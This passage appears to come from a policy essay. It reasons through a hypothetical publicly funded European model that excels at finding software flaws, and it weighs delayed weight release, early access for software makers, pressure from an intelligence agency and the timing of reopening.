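Suppose that a public laboratory in a European country trains a model that finds software flaws slightly better than the best closed model, and much better than anything free to download. This is unlikely to happen soon, since Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing power and is far behind the best closed models. A laboratory could get there with less computing power by starting from a strong open model and training it only to find flaws, much as the Shanghai laboratory built Intern-S1 on Qwen3. Others could then copy the approach, so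 the laboratory's lead might be short.

The team would probably learn of the ability first, when it tested the model before release. By then a fully open project might already have published much of its data, code and methods. If Ai2's figure applied, a well-equipped rival with that material could skip up to four-fifths of the work. Withholding only the weights would do little to stop that rival, but it would still stop criminals who cannot afford to train a model.

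The easiest first step would be to delay releasing the weights and give selected users online access to the model. Public projects already have some of the equipment for this. CSCS has launched a service that lets Swiss academics use Apertus 1.5 on the centre's computers. The laboratory could give browser and operating system makers early access in the same way, so that they could start fixing flaws before attackers had the model. It might do this on its own initiative, as Anthropic did, or at its ministry's request.

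The country's intelligence agency would soon take an interest and might want some flaws left unfixed so that it could use them. Like the NSA in the 1970s, it would gain from secrecy while others, in this case hospitals, banks and software companies, would suffer most of the harm. Universities and companies were in a position to resist the NSA, but a laboratory that depends on the state for its salaries and computers would find that harder.

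How long a closure stays worthwhile depends on whom it is meant to stop. Suppose the publicly funded model is two months ahead of the best closed one, and open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which is AISI's figure. A major power with its own frontier companies would have an equivalent in about two months, while criminals who rely on free downloads would wait six to nine months. Under the invented values in the earlier closure model, closing is worthwhile only if it delays rivals by more than eight months. It would therefore clearly not be worthwhile against the major power, and would be a close call against the criminals.

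The precedents suggest that the government would hold back this version and leave the earlier ones online. Allied agencies would probably get access before allied companies. The laboratory would have a strong case for publishing the weights once a free model performed as well, perhaps within a year, but the agency would probably ask for longer. If officials had set an end date at the start, as they did for the temporary satellite conditions, the agency would have to justify an extension. Without an end date, the laboratory would have to persuade its own funder to reopen the model, with fewer supporters than the software companies had in 2000.
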